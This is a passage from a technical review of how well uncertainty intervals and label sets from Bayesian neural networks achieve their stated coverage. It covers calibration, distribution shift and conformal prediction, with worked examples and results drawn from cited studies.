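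The coverage of intervals from variational inference has thus ranged from well under 60% to slightly above the nominal level, depending on the data, the tuning and the treatment of noise. Because the choice of method does not reliably predict coverage, a developer needs to measure it on the network that people will use.

### Label sets and calibration error

Coverage usually looks better for label sets than for regression intervals. On CIFAR-10, all seven methods that Kompa and colleagues compared covered more than their nominal 95%. Even a single network trained in the ordinary way covered 96.9%, with an average of 1.26 labels per set. An ensemble covered 99.2% with 1.49 labels, and variational inference covered 97.9% with 1.56. On handwritten digits, every method covered at least 99.7%.

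Kompa and colleagues attribute this high coverage to accuracy. A label set always contains the most probable label, so the sets' coverage cannot be lower than the network's accuracy. Suppose a network is right for 97% of images and always assigns a probability of 99.9% to its top label. Each set then contains only that label, so coverage is 97%, which is above the nominal level. But the network is almost certain of a wrong label for the other 3% of images, and the size of the set doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

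Adding whole labels to a set until their total probability reaches at least 95% also raises coverage. If the three most probable labels have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, the set needs two labels, which together hold 98%. Even correct probabilities would therefore give more than 95% coverage. It is better to compare the measured coverage with the average total probability in the sets. For the overconfident network in the example, these are 97% and 99.9%, which reveals the error. It also helps to count separately the cases where the top label has less than 95% probability, because the sets include other labels only in those cases.

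Expected calibration error measures something different. The developer sorts the test cases into bins by the probability of the top label, and in each bin compares the average probability with the share of correct labels:

expected calibration error = Σ over bins (share of cases in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The calibration error of a network's first choice can be zero while its label sets cover too little. Suppose a network always gives its first choice a probability of 80%, its second choice 15% and eight other labels the remaining 5%. If the first choice is right 80% of the time, the calibration error is zero. But if the second choice is right only 5% of the time, the 95% sets, which contain the first two labels, cover 85%. Sets can also have the stated coverage when the calibration error is not zero. If a network is right 95% of the time but always 99.9% confident, its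 95% sets contain only the first choice and cover 95%, while its calibration error is 4.9 percentage points.

Both measures average over many cases, so very different methods can score alike. In *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*, three approximate Bayesian methods predicted deaths from prostate cancer. They separated high-risk from low-risk patients equally well and had equivalent calibration errors. A doctor could not use these scores to decide which method's uncertainty to trust for a particular patient.

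### Coverage of the true function

Test outputs contain noise, so measuring coverage on them is a weak check of an interval for the function itself. In the electricity example, the standard deviation was 0.3 for the function and 0.4 for the noise. If the developer's program halved the function's standard deviation by mistake, the 95% interval for the function would cover only 67%, but the interval for a new reading would still cover 91%. With more training data, the error becomes very hard to detect. If the extra data reduced the correct standard deviation to 0.05 and the program gave 0.025, coverage of new readings would fall by just 0.13 percentage points, and the developer would need over 200,000 test readings to detect that reliably.

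A better test on the same data would not solve the problem without further assumptions. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) proves that, without assumptions about the data, estimating the median output at an input is as hard as predicting the next output. When no input occurs twice, an extremely jagged curve without noise can produce the same data as a smooth curve with noise. An interval guaranteed to cover the median in both cases must be about as wide as a prediction interval. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar results for the mean.

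If the engineer takes 100 independent readings at exactly 35 degrees, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.04, so she can compare this average with the interval for the function. This checks the interval at one temperature. She would need to repeat the check at many temperatures, or for many buildings, to estimate coverage.

### Coverage at each input

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that a doctor's intervals can have good marginal coverage even if they miss for every patient under 25. They restate a theorem by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman about methods that would prevent this. If a method has at least 95% coverage at almost every input, for every possible distribution of the data, then its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of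 occurring exactly.

The theorem holds because data can never rule out an exception at an input nobody has observed. Suppose a method's intervals have 95% coverage at 21.37 degrees for every possible building. One possible building uses a normal amount of electricity except in a tiny band around 21.37 degrees, where it uses a million times as much. If the band is narrow enough, thirty readings will almost certainly miss it, so the method receives the same data as from a normal building. To cover the exceptional reading 95% of the time, the method must also include that enormous value in about 95% of its intervals for normal buildings. The same is true of any other value, so the expected length is infinite. The theorem doesn't apply to inputs that recur exactly, such as days of the week, because a user can collect data for each of them.

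Weakening the requirement helps surprisingly little. Barber and colleagues consider methods that cover 95% within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Intervals with 99.5% marginal coverage achieve this, because even if all the misses fall in one such group, they amount to at most 0.5/10, or 5%, of it. These intervals are wider than necessary for most people, but they prove that no method can do substantially better for all such groups at once. Guarantees are more practical when the user requires coverage only within simpler groups, such as patients who resemble each other.

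A Bayesian neural network may still have good conditional coverage. Its prior makes a sudden spike at 21.37 degrees very improbable, so its intervals can stay finite. If the real building has no such spike, the intervals may cover well at every temperature. But this depends on the prior, and a test set can check coverage only in groups with enough cases.

Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues turn this into a procedure in *Identifying Trust Regions of Bayesian Neural Networks*. They look for regions of the input space that contain data and test whether the network's stated uncertainty fits the test outputs in each. One of their tests compares the number of covered outputs with the binomial distribution. Using one of their formulas, they recommend 380 test cases per region when testing for deviations of five percentage points from 95% at the 5% significance level. In an example with a cubic curve,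 they sampled the posterior with a self-tuning form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and still found regions where the stated uncertainty was significantly too large or too small. They tried the procedure only on problems with a single input. With many inputs, most regions would contain too few cases.

### Testing epistemic uncertainty

In classification, the sampled networks each give a probability, and their spread represents epistemic uncertainty. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a test of this spread for problems with two classes. He calls a model epistemically calibrated if, among all cases with the same distribution of sampled probabilities, the event happens as often as the mean of that distribution. An equivalent condition is

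average of (p − φ)² over the sampled probabilities φ = variance of φ

where p is the actual frequency of the event in those cases.

Hoarau's test is stricter than an ordinary calibration check. Suppose the networks' average probability for an event is 70% in two sets of cases of equal size. The event happens 80% of the time in the set where the networks nearly agree, and 60% of the time in the set where they disagree strongly. Its frequency across both sets is 70%, so an ordinary calibration check misses the errors that Hoarau's test detects in each set.

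However, the test does not show whether the spread has the right size. For any distribution of φ, the left-hand side equals the variance of φ plus (p − mean of φ)². The variance cancels, so the condition requires only that the mean be right. If every network gives 70%, or half give 50% and half give 90%, the model passes as long as the event happens 70% of the time. The test can therefore detect bias in the average forecast where the networks disagree, but it cannot confirm that an interval for the probability has its stated coverage.

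To apply the test, Hoarau groups cases in which all the networks give similar probabilities. Dividing each of ten networks' probabilities into five ranges would create almost ten million possible groups, so he suggests clustering the cases instead. Sampling error adds about 0.005 to the squared error when a group has 50 cases and a frequency near one half.

Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated in this sense on artificial data that suited its assumptions. Hoarau also compressed CIFAR-10 and split it into ten two-class problems, on which Bayesian logistic regression was the second worst of the methods designed to represent this kind of uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout and a closely related method did well.

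### Simulations with a known truth

A developer who generates the data knows its true distribution and can test much more. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) uses points in a plane drawn from two overlapping classes, so the exact probability of each class is known at every point. It compares four neural network methods, including an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout, with two other Bayesian models. All six were fairly well calibrated where there were many training points.

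On one of the two datasets, the neural networks' estimates were wrong towards the edge of the data. The spread of the estimates around the circle shrank as the training set grew, whether or not they were close to the truth. Far outside the data, most of the networks gave the second class a probability of about 1, with almost no uncertainty, although the correct probability under the formula that generated the data is practically zero. A held-out test set would contain almost no points that far out.

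This kind of check is routine in simulation-based inference. Scientists often have a simulator that turns parameters θ, such as the density of matter in the universe, into artificial observations x, but no usable formula for the likelihood. They simulate many pairs (θ, x) and train a network to output a posterior for θ given x. To check the posteriors, they simulate new pairs and compute the share in which the network's credible region contains the θ that produced x. This share, called expected coverage, is the prior-averaged coverage defined earlier, applied to θ.

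Here the scientist can test coverage of the hidden quantity itself. If the simulator is fast, she can also fix θ, simulate many observations from it and measure coverage for that one value.

*Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation* (2022) plots expected coverage against the nominal level. The curve follows the diagonal if the posterior is calibrated, lies above it if the posterior is conservative and lies below it if the posterior is overconfident. The paper reports that a common method was often overconfident, especially after few simulations. It also summarises each plot by the area between the curve and the diagonal, counted as negative below the diagonal. This area can be near zero even when 95% intervals cover too little, because excess coverage at low levels can cancel the shortfall.

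With few simulations, many different networks fit the training pairs equally well, and Bayesian neural networks should handle this situation. Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues (2024) tested this with mean-field variational inference in *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks*. They first checked expected coverage before training. Gaussian priors on the weights failed this check at every standard deviation shown, so there was little reason to expect good coverage after training on only a few simulations.

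Delaunoy and colleagues then designed a better prior for the network's weights. Before seeing x, the correct forecast for θ is its prior, p(θ), which has exactly the right expected coverage at every level. They defined a Gaussian process centred on that forecast and adjusted the means and spreads of the weights' prior to match the process as closely as possible. The resulting networks gave conservative posteriors after only about ten simulations. At a posterior temperature of 0.01, the networks needed fewer simulations to give the true θ a high probability density, but were sometimes overconfident.

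The prior p(θ) passes the coverage check even though it ignores the observation, so Delaunoy and colleagues also report the average log density that the posterior gives to the true θ. By that measure, their networks at the ordinary temperature needed more simulations than other methods to do equally well. Delaunoy (2024) accepts this drawback in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, arguing that a region that is too narrow can lead scientists to reject a correct theory, whereas one that is too wide only delays the rejection of a wrong theory.

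Their last test used simulations of how matter clusters in the universe. The full collection of 44,100 simulations took over 35 million processor hours, or about 800 hours each. They used 1,800 for training and 200 for testing. The Bayesian network needed a temperature below 1 to predict reasonably well, and at 0.01 its coverage was conservative. A single network could be overconfident when trained on few simulations. With 200 test cases, the standard error at 95% coverage is 1.5 percentage points, so the test could have missed a small shortfall. The test also measures coverage only on simulated universes, so it would not detect a shortfall caused by real galaxies clustering in a way that the simulator leaves out.

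## Checking coverage when the data change

Measuring 95% coverage on held-out readings from one building does not guarantee the same coverage in another building, or in the same building next year. In *SteelAgent* (2026), a system that predicts the properties of steel, the 90% intervals for tensile strength covered 91.0% of cases in the most favourable test, but only 37.6% when the developers held out an entire data source. The average width stayed between 357 and 412 megapascals in all the tests, so it gave little indication that coverage had fallen. These intervals are not Bayesian, but a Bayesian neural network would have the same problem, because nobody can be certain from the training sources how a new source will differ.

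### Changes in inputs and changes in the response

In a covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the outputs depend on them as before. In the earlier building example, coverage was 98% in mild hours, 68% in hot ones and 95% overall. If the share of hot hours rises from 10% to 40% in summer, marginal coverage falls to 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 68% = 86%. The engineer can calculate this in advance from her held-out data if the new hot hours resemble the old ones.

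A covariate shift can also raise coverage. In an example from *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), the noise has standard deviation 1 + x, and an interval of ±2.51 covers 90% of outputs when x is uniform between 0 and 1. When smaller values of x become more common, the same interval covers 94.6%.

If the new inputs lie outside the training range, the engineer has no held-out readings to reweight. Coverage at 40 degrees then depends on how the network's architecture and prior shape its predictions beyond the hottest training day.

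The response can also change while the inputs stay the same. For example, the building may use less electricity at every temperature after a department moves out. Suppose the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the 95% interval extends 0.98 to each side of the prediction. If electricity use then falls by 1 at every temperature, coverage drops to 48%, although the temperatures and the intervals look the same as before.

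### Seven engineering datasets

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured the coverage of 95% intervals as the data changed by increasing amounts. Under the mild change, the new cases favoured one end of a variable such as temperature but overlapped with the training data. Under the severe change, five datasets required predictions beyond the training range, such as the strength of concrete older than any training specimen. Of the other two, one introduced a new type of engine fault and the other covered an air-quality sensor's first winter. The networks had separate outputs for the mean and the noise, so their intervals included both noise in the data and uncertainty about the model.

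| Method | Coverage, same source | Coverage, mild change | Worst group, mild change | Coverage, severe change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variational inference | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% |

Under the severe change, the variational network's root-mean-square error rose from 6% to 30% of the range of the outputs. Its 95% intervals had an average width of 29% of that range, so a typical error was larger than the distance from the prediction to either end of the interval.

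Coverage was lowest on the five datasets that required predictions beyond the training range. Across the eleven methods that always gave an interval, it averaged 46% on those five datasets and 81% on the other two. The Gaussian process had the highest coverage of the four methods in the table, but its intervals were wide. With one common setting, it covered every new case in a ship propulsion dataset by giving intervals twice as wide as the whole range of outputs.

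The sensor data show that an engineer may get little warning of a drop in coverage. At most 1.6% of the winter readings were outside the earlier range on any single input, but the cold and the sensor's ageing had changed how its signals related to carbon monoxide. In one run, the ensemble's coverage was close to nominal on held-out readings from before December, but it covered only 77% to 84% of readings each month from December to March.

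Better tuning on the original source did not solve the problem. Lawal and colleagues found that settings that improved the intervals on validation data also tended to improve them on new cases from the same source and under the mild change. Under the severe change, the correlation with validation performance was only 0.04. Because the study used seven datasets and approximate posteriors, it cannot give a typical coverage rate for Bayesian networks. It does show that intervals can have close to their stated coverage on a random test split but very poor coverage when the data change.

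### Rotated, shifted and corrupted images

Label sets can fail in the same way. Kompa and colleagues took networks trained on upright handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and tested them on digits rotated by 15 to 180 degrees. They also tested CIFAR-10 networks on photographs shifted sideways, with pixels that left one edge re-entering at the other, and on photographs with 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities. The table gives the coverage of 95% label sets, with the average number of labels per set in brackets.

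| Method | Upright digits | Rotated digits | Shifted photographs | Corrupted photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variational inference | over 99% (1.5) | 71% (4.9) | 95% (1.9) | 88% (2.2) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | over 99% (1.1) | 55% (2.3) | 97% (2.1) | 89% (2.3) |
| Deep ensemble | over 99% (1.0) | 52% (2.1) | 98% (1.9) | 91% (2.4) |
| Single ordinary network | over 99% (1.0) | 47% (1.7) | 93% (1.5) | 82% (1.8) |

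The sets grew when the images changed, but on the rotated digits they did not grow nearly enough to keep the stated coverage. Variational inference had the best coverage there, partly because its sets were so large. They contained 4.9 of the ten digits on average, and random sets of that size would include the correct digit 49% of the time.

The averages for rotated digits combine very different cases. At 15 degrees, every method still covered at least 95%. At 180 degrees, a 6 looks like a 9 but keeps the label 6, so the rotation changes which label goes with that shape as well as changing the image. Classifying it as a 9 is reasonable for a network trained only on upright digits, so part of the lost coverage is not due to poor uncertainty estimates.

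The results for shifted photographs are much better. Most methods kept at least 95% coverage on average, with about two labels per set. The exceptions were the single network and two methods that treated only the last layer as uncertain. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the ensemble had 92% coverage, but its average set grew from 13 to 105 of the thousand possible labels.

### A near-exact posterior on corrupted images

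A more accurate posterior can perform worse under such changes. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, the near-exact posterior that Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo had the best accuracy and log-likelihood of the methods they compared. On corrupted photographs it was the worst by both measures, behind deep ensembles, stochastic-gradient sampling and mean-field inference. At high intensities of corruption, even a single ordinary network did better. Under the strongest pixelation, the ordinary network classified 69% of the photographs correctly, compared with 44% for the sampled posterior.

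Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced much of this to weights about which the training data contain no information. The pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are always black, with value zero. The weight v of such a pixel in a hidden unit only ever multiplies zero, so it has no effect on any training output. Write u for all the other weights. If the prior treats v as independent of u, then

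p(u, v | D) ∝ p(D | u) p(u) × p(v)

The likelihood does not contain v, so the posterior for v is the same as its prior, however many images the training set contains.

Suppose the prior standard deviation is 0.1 and a corruption sets 100 such pixels to 1. Each hidden unit's input then changes by the sum of 100 independent random weights, which has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1. The change differs from one sampled network to the next.

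In a linear model, these amounts would average out and only widen the interval without changing the prediction, but in a network they do not average out. For example, a ReLU unit with an input of −0.5 on the clean image outputs zero. After the corruption, its input is positive in 31% of the sampled networks, and its average output across all the samples is 0.20. Many such changes in the first layer pass through the later layers and can change the predicted label.

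A point estimate avoids this problem. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights moves the weights toward the peak of the posterior. For v that peak is at zero, so the pixel doesn't affect the network's output even when it becomes active. Without the penalty, v stays near its starting value, which is usually small. A deep ensemble averages several such networks, so it also avoids the problem.

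The problem extends beyond black pixels. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal in training, the data constrain only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior spread. The same happens for any weighted sum of inputs that is constant in training. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter all over the image, this happens only if the sum is constant within every small patch. Moving an image sideways leaves most patches intact, but random noise makes these sums vary. This fits the experiments, in which noise did much more harm than shifts.

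Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by adding noise to MNIST images only in directions where the training images hardly vary. This noise sharply reduced the accuracy of the sampled posterior but not that of the point estimate. Noise in the directions where the training images vary most affected both about equally.

Approximate posteriors can escape some of the damage because they are inaccurate. The next table gives accuracy for a fully connected network on MNIST.

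| Test images | Point estimate | Mean-field inference | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Random noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |

Mean-field inference can reproduce the prior for the weight of an always-black pixel, but generally not for a combination of weights, because it treats the weights as independent. It therefore misses much of the spread that harms the more exact posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues suggest that a good result on corrupted images may thus indicate a poor approximation.

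Cooling the posterior should also help, because at a temperature of 0.001 a weight that the training data don't constrain has only about 3% of its prior standard deviation. On noisy MNIST digits, cooling raised the sampled posterior's accuracy to that of ordinary training, but it helped little with other corruptions.

These experiments measured accuracy, log-likelihood and calibration error, but not the coverage of label sets. Random weights can make a network both less accurate and less confident, so its label sets may grow. With a smaller CIFAR-10 network, the sampled posterior had better average log-likelihood and calibration error on corrupted images than the point estimate, but it was much worse than the ensemble at high corruption intensities. *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) also reports that deep ensembles outperformed dropout and a Laplace-type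 posterior on corrupted CIFAR-100 images at every intensity.

### Changing the prior for unseen directions

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed a prior that gives little variance to weights the training data cannot inform. For the first layer it is

p(w) = N(0, αΣ + εI)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. In a direction where the inputs never vary, Σ contributes nothing and the prior variance is only ε. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

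It raised the accuracy of a convolutional network on noisy MNIST digits from 32.7% to 58.3%. On CIFAR-10 it improved results for most corruptions and often made the sampled posterior competitive with deep ensembles. It hardly helped with MNIST's fog and brightness corruptions, which change the average pixel value. A different prior, which keeps the sum of each filter's weights close to zero, greatly improved those results.

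Higher accuracy on corrupted images does not make this a better prior for intervals in general. Suppose the engineer includes a holiday indicator in the electricity model, but her training data contain no holidays, so the indicator is always zero, like a black pixel. With the new prior, the indicator has almost no effect on the network's predictions, and the interval on the first holiday is the usual ±0.98. If electricity use is 1 lower on holidays, that interval's coverage is 48%. In a linear model with the prior N(0, 1) for the holiday effect, the interval would widen to ±2.19 and cover 99%.

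The engineer would want the network to ignore a stray bright pixel but to become uncertain about a holiday. Neither input changed in the training data, so the data can't be used to tell the two cases apart. The engineer has to choose based on what each input means.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) use a prior that depends on the new inputs as well as the training inputs, and increases the uncertainty for inputs far from the training data. They train on small random samples of the original data to imitate possible shifts. They report substantially better uncertainty estimates under covariate shift, but the method cannot anticipate a change in the response that leaves the inputs the same.

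### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Bayesian uncertainty can still help users recognise inputs unlike the training data. The usual score is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input receives a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on photographs of house numbers, where the sampled posterior scored 0.88 and the deep ensemble 0.85. On photographs from CIFAR-100, which are more like the training images, they scored 0.86 and 0.85. A specialised detector scored higher on both datasets, with 0.99 on the house numbers and 0.88 on CIFAR-100.

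More recent evaluations also support using uncertainty in this way. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty methods, tested ImageNet networks and found that several methods, including deep ensembles, clearly beat a single network. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared three measures of epistemic uncertainty on CIFAR-10 networks. Mutual information, which is high when the sampled networks confidently disagree, best separated familiar from unfamiliar images.

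Detecting unfamiliar inputs, like active learning, depends on the order of the uncertainties and not on their size. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on familiar inputs and 5 on unfamiliar ones, and every interval is ±0.98 for familiar inputs and ±1.96 for unfamiliar ones. The widths separate the two groups perfectly, but the intervals cover 95% of familiar outputs and only 30% of unfamiliar ones. In the engineering benchmark, the ensembles' wider intervals also tended to go with larger errors under the severe change, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but the intervals covered only 60% of outputs.

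Coverage is impossible when an input belongs to none of the classes a network can predict. A network trained on CIFAR-10 can assign only labels such as "cat" or "truck", so no set of labels it produces for a photograph of a house number can include the right one. The only useful response is to flag the photograph as unfamiliar.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain why a good detector need not know much about prediction errors. The best possible detection score for an input x is

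p_unfamiliar(x) / p_familiar(x)

the ratio of how common the input is in the two populations. This ratio does not involve the network's predictions at all. An unusual input may be easy to predict, and a common one may be hard. They compared fourteen methods on CIFAR-10 photographs that many people had labelled, which gave them an estimate of the true label probabilities. The ranking by detection was largely unlike the ranking by how well each method identified the avoidable part of the network's error.

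A detector that examines only inputs also cannot detect a change in the response. It would have found little unusual in any single input from the air-quality sensor.

### Testing for a change before and after deployment

Before deployment, a developer can imitate the expected change by holding out a whole building, the hottest days or the latest months, instead of random readings. Low coverage in such a test is a strong reason not to trust the intervals under similar conditions. High coverage is weaker evidence that the intervals can be trusted, because the next building may differ in another way.

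As outcomes arrive after deployment, the developer can count how many fall outside their intervals. Among twenty independent readings, correct 95% intervals miss one on average, while intervals with 54% coverage miss about nine, so a drop as large as the variational network's would show quickly. A drop to 90% would mean an average of only two misses in twenty and could take hundreds of readings to confirm. *SteelAgent* notes that a shortfall in coverage does not identify the type of change, so the developer still has to find out whether the inputs or the response changed.

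## Correcting the intervals

A developer whose 95% intervals contain only 80% of held-out outputs can correct the intervals without knowing which assumption failed. Some corrections rescale the network's forecasts using data it was not trained on, while others change the posterior. A correction may restore coverage for new outputs but not for the underlying function, or the reverse.

### Split conformal prediction

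Conformal prediction sets an interval's width from the errors that a model makes on known cases. Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, describe a split version for Bayesian models that needs only one fit. It can measure errors in several ways. The steps below divide each error by the network's stated standard deviation, for a target of 95% and 99 held-out cases, called the calibration set:

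1. Fit the Bayesian network to the training data only.
2. For each calibration case, compute the mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x) of the posterior predictive distribution.
3. Compute the score |y − m(x)| / s(x).
4. Sort the 99 scores and call the 95th smallest q.
5. For a new input x′, report the interval m(x′) ± q × s(x′).

If the network's forecasts are Gaussian and correct, q will be close to 1.96. If its stated spread is half the real spread, q will be close to 3.92, which doubles the width of the intervals. With n calibration cases, the developer sets q to the score whose rank is 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. With fewer than 19 cases, that rank exceeds n, so the interval must be infinite.

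The proof requires the 99 calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable. The network saw none of them in training, so their scores S₁ to S₁₀₀ are exchangeable too, where S₁₀₀ belongs to the new case. Without ties, S₁₀₀ is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The interval contains the new output exactly when S₁₀₀ ≤ q, which happens exactly when S₁₀₀ is among the 95 smallest of the 100 scores. Hence

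P(the interval contains y′) = P(rank of S₁₀₀ ≤ 95) = 95/100

Ties can only raise this probability. The proof does not rely on the prior, the likelihood or the accuracy of the sampler. A bad network makes large errors, which give a large q and wide intervals. Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets*, recommend the method because they prefer wider intervals to lost coverage when assumptions are wrong.

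The 95% is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases, but a developer usually has only one calibration set. Let F(q) be the probability that a new score is at most q. If the cases are independent and the scores continuous, each F(Sᵢ) is uniform between 0 and 1. The coverage for one calibration set is then the 95th smallest of 99 uniform random numbers, which follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution:

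mean = 95/100 = 95%

standard deviation = √(95 × 5 / (100² × 101)) = 2.2 percentage points

About one calibration set in forty gives coverage below 90%. With 999 calibration cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

A developer who wants more certainty about coverage from 99 calibration cases can use the 98th smallest score. Coverage is then at least 95% for about 96% of calibration sets, but with Gaussian errors the intervals are typically about a fifth wider. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection* (Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of high-probability guarantee into a Bayesian method.

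### What the Bayesian model still contributes

Conformal prediction uses one factor q for all inputs, so the network still determines where the intervals are wide or narrow. In the earlier example with uneven noise, the standard deviation was 1 for half the inputs and 3 for the other half. A network that predicts 0.5 and 1.5 is overconfident everywhere, but the ratio between its predictions is correct. With a large calibration set, q approaches 3.92, and the intervals extend 1.96 and 5.88 to each side, which gives 95% coverage in both halves. A network that predicts the same standard deviation everywhere needs intervals of ±4.93 to reach 95% coverage overall, and they cover only 90% of the noisy half. These intervals are also about a quarter wider on average.

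A good prior can also make the intervals narrower. Deliu and Liseo tested this on counts of successes, with a true success rate of 0.7 and a nominal level of 90%. With strong priors, the coverage of ordinary Bayesian intervals fell below 90%, while that of the conformal intervals stayed above 90% whatever the prior. The conformal intervals were narrowest when the prior agreed with the data.

The network can also determine the shape of the prediction set. If a building uses either very little or a lot of electricity at the same temperature, the smallest 95% set has two separate ranges. In an experiment where the output distribution had several peaks, Wu and colleagues reduced the average size of the set from 4.82 to 2.07 by keeping only the outputs with the highest predictive density.

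The thesis *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) calls the reliability of Bayesian learning "empirical" and that of conformal prediction "certified". Huang also warns that conformal sets tend to be uninformative when the underlying model is poor. A developer therefore still has reason to improve the network, even though coverage no longer depends on its quality.

### What conformal prediction does not supply

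The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all inputs. No method can guarantee coverage at every input without further assumptions. A single factor also cannot correct a network that is overconfident in hot hours and underconfident in mild ones. With enough data, the developer can compute a separate q for each group of hours. At a 95% target, each group needs at least 19 calibration cases, and many more for its coverage to be stable.

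The guarantee also fails if the response to the same inputs changes. In the earlier example where electricity use dropped at every temperature, calibrating the intervals on readings from before the drop would not have prevented the loss of coverage.

Changes in the inputs are easier to handle. Stanton and colleagues use a version that weights each calibration score by how common its input is in the new population relative to the calibration set. If hot hours rise from 10% to 40% of all hours, each hot score gets a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and each mild score 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. The developer must know or estimate these ratios, and the relationship between input and output must stay the same. The new case also gets a weight. If its share of the total weight exceeds 5%, the method cannot exclude any output and the 95% interval becomes infinite, which is sensible for an input unlike any in the calibration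 set.

Another problem arises when an algorithm chooses which data to collect. In Bayesian optimisation, the results so far determine the next experiment, so the cases are not exchangeable. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not apply there, although their method often improved coverage in practice.

Conformal scores compare forecasts with noisy observations, so the coverage guarantee applies to a new observation, not to the underlying function. The conformal interval also does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

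### Conformal methods that use all the data

With thirty readings, setting aside 19 would leave the engineer 11 to fit ten weights. Full conformal prediction avoids the split. The engineer picks a candidate value y for the new output, adds it to the data as if she had observed it, and refits the model. She then scores each of the 31 cases by the posterior predictive density of its output. The candidate stays in the prediction set if more than 5% of the scores, including its own, are no higher than its own. She repeats this for a grid of candidates.

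Refitting a Bayesian model for every candidate would take far too long. Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, reweight the existing posterior samples instead. The density for case i after adding the candidate is approximately

Σₜ ωₜ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w⁽ᵗ⁾), with ωₜ proportional to p(y | x′, w⁽ᵗ⁾)

where the weights ωₜ sum to 1. Samples that make the candidate probable thus count for more.

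They tested the method on linear and logistic regressions with a nominal level of 80%. The diabetes data had 442 patients, and one of the two priors strongly favoured noise levels that were too low. The simulated data had five groups with different noise levels, but the model assumed the levels were equal. The table gives coverage, with the average interval width or number of labels in brackets.

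| Test | Bayesian intervals or sets | Conformal intervals or sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes, reasonable prior | 81% (1.84) | 81% (1.87) |
| Diabetes, bad prior | 56% (1.14) | 81% (1.87) |
| Simulated data, noisiest group | 52% (3.61) | 81% (7.27) |
| Simulated data, quietest group | 100% (3.57) | 84% (1.23) |
| Breast cancer, two possible labels | 99% (1.06) | 81% (0.81) |

For the simulated data, Fong and Holmes ranked the scores within each group, which guarantees the stated coverage for each group if its cases are exchangeable.

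The breast cancer result is less useful than it looks, because the method brought coverage down to the target mainly by giving no answer for about a fifth of the patients. An average of 0.81 labels per set means that at least 19% of the sets were empty. An empty set always misses, so nearly all the misses must have been empty sets. The Bayesian sets contained the correct label 99% of the time and averaged barely more than one label.

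Unlike the guarantee for split conformal prediction, the guarantee for full conformal prediction also depends on the computation. Fong and Holmes note that poor posterior samples can break the exchangeability of the scores, and that reweighting may fail if the new case would change the posterior a lot. This is a serious concern for large networks. If every sampled network fits the thirty readings closely but none passes near the candidate value, reweighting cannot reproduce the effect of a refit, so the method may reject values that a real refit would accept. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) develops an approximation for neural networks.

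The grid of candidate values also affects coverage. In *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (2026), a fixed grid of 100 candidates did not give the desired coverage. The researchers had to extend the grid outwards until the method rejected the most extreme candidates.

Coverage also moved towards its target in *CBMA* (2025), which averages several Bayesian models. The conformal version reduced coverage from 83% to 80% and average interval length from 3.16 to 2.68. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) compares a conformal method with Bayesian neural networks sampled by Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family that includes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On ten benchmark functions with a nominal level of 90%, coverage was about 55% for the networks and close to 90% for the conformal method. The conformal method did not correct the same networks, so the comparison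 does not show how much wider their intervals needed to be.

### Temperature scaling

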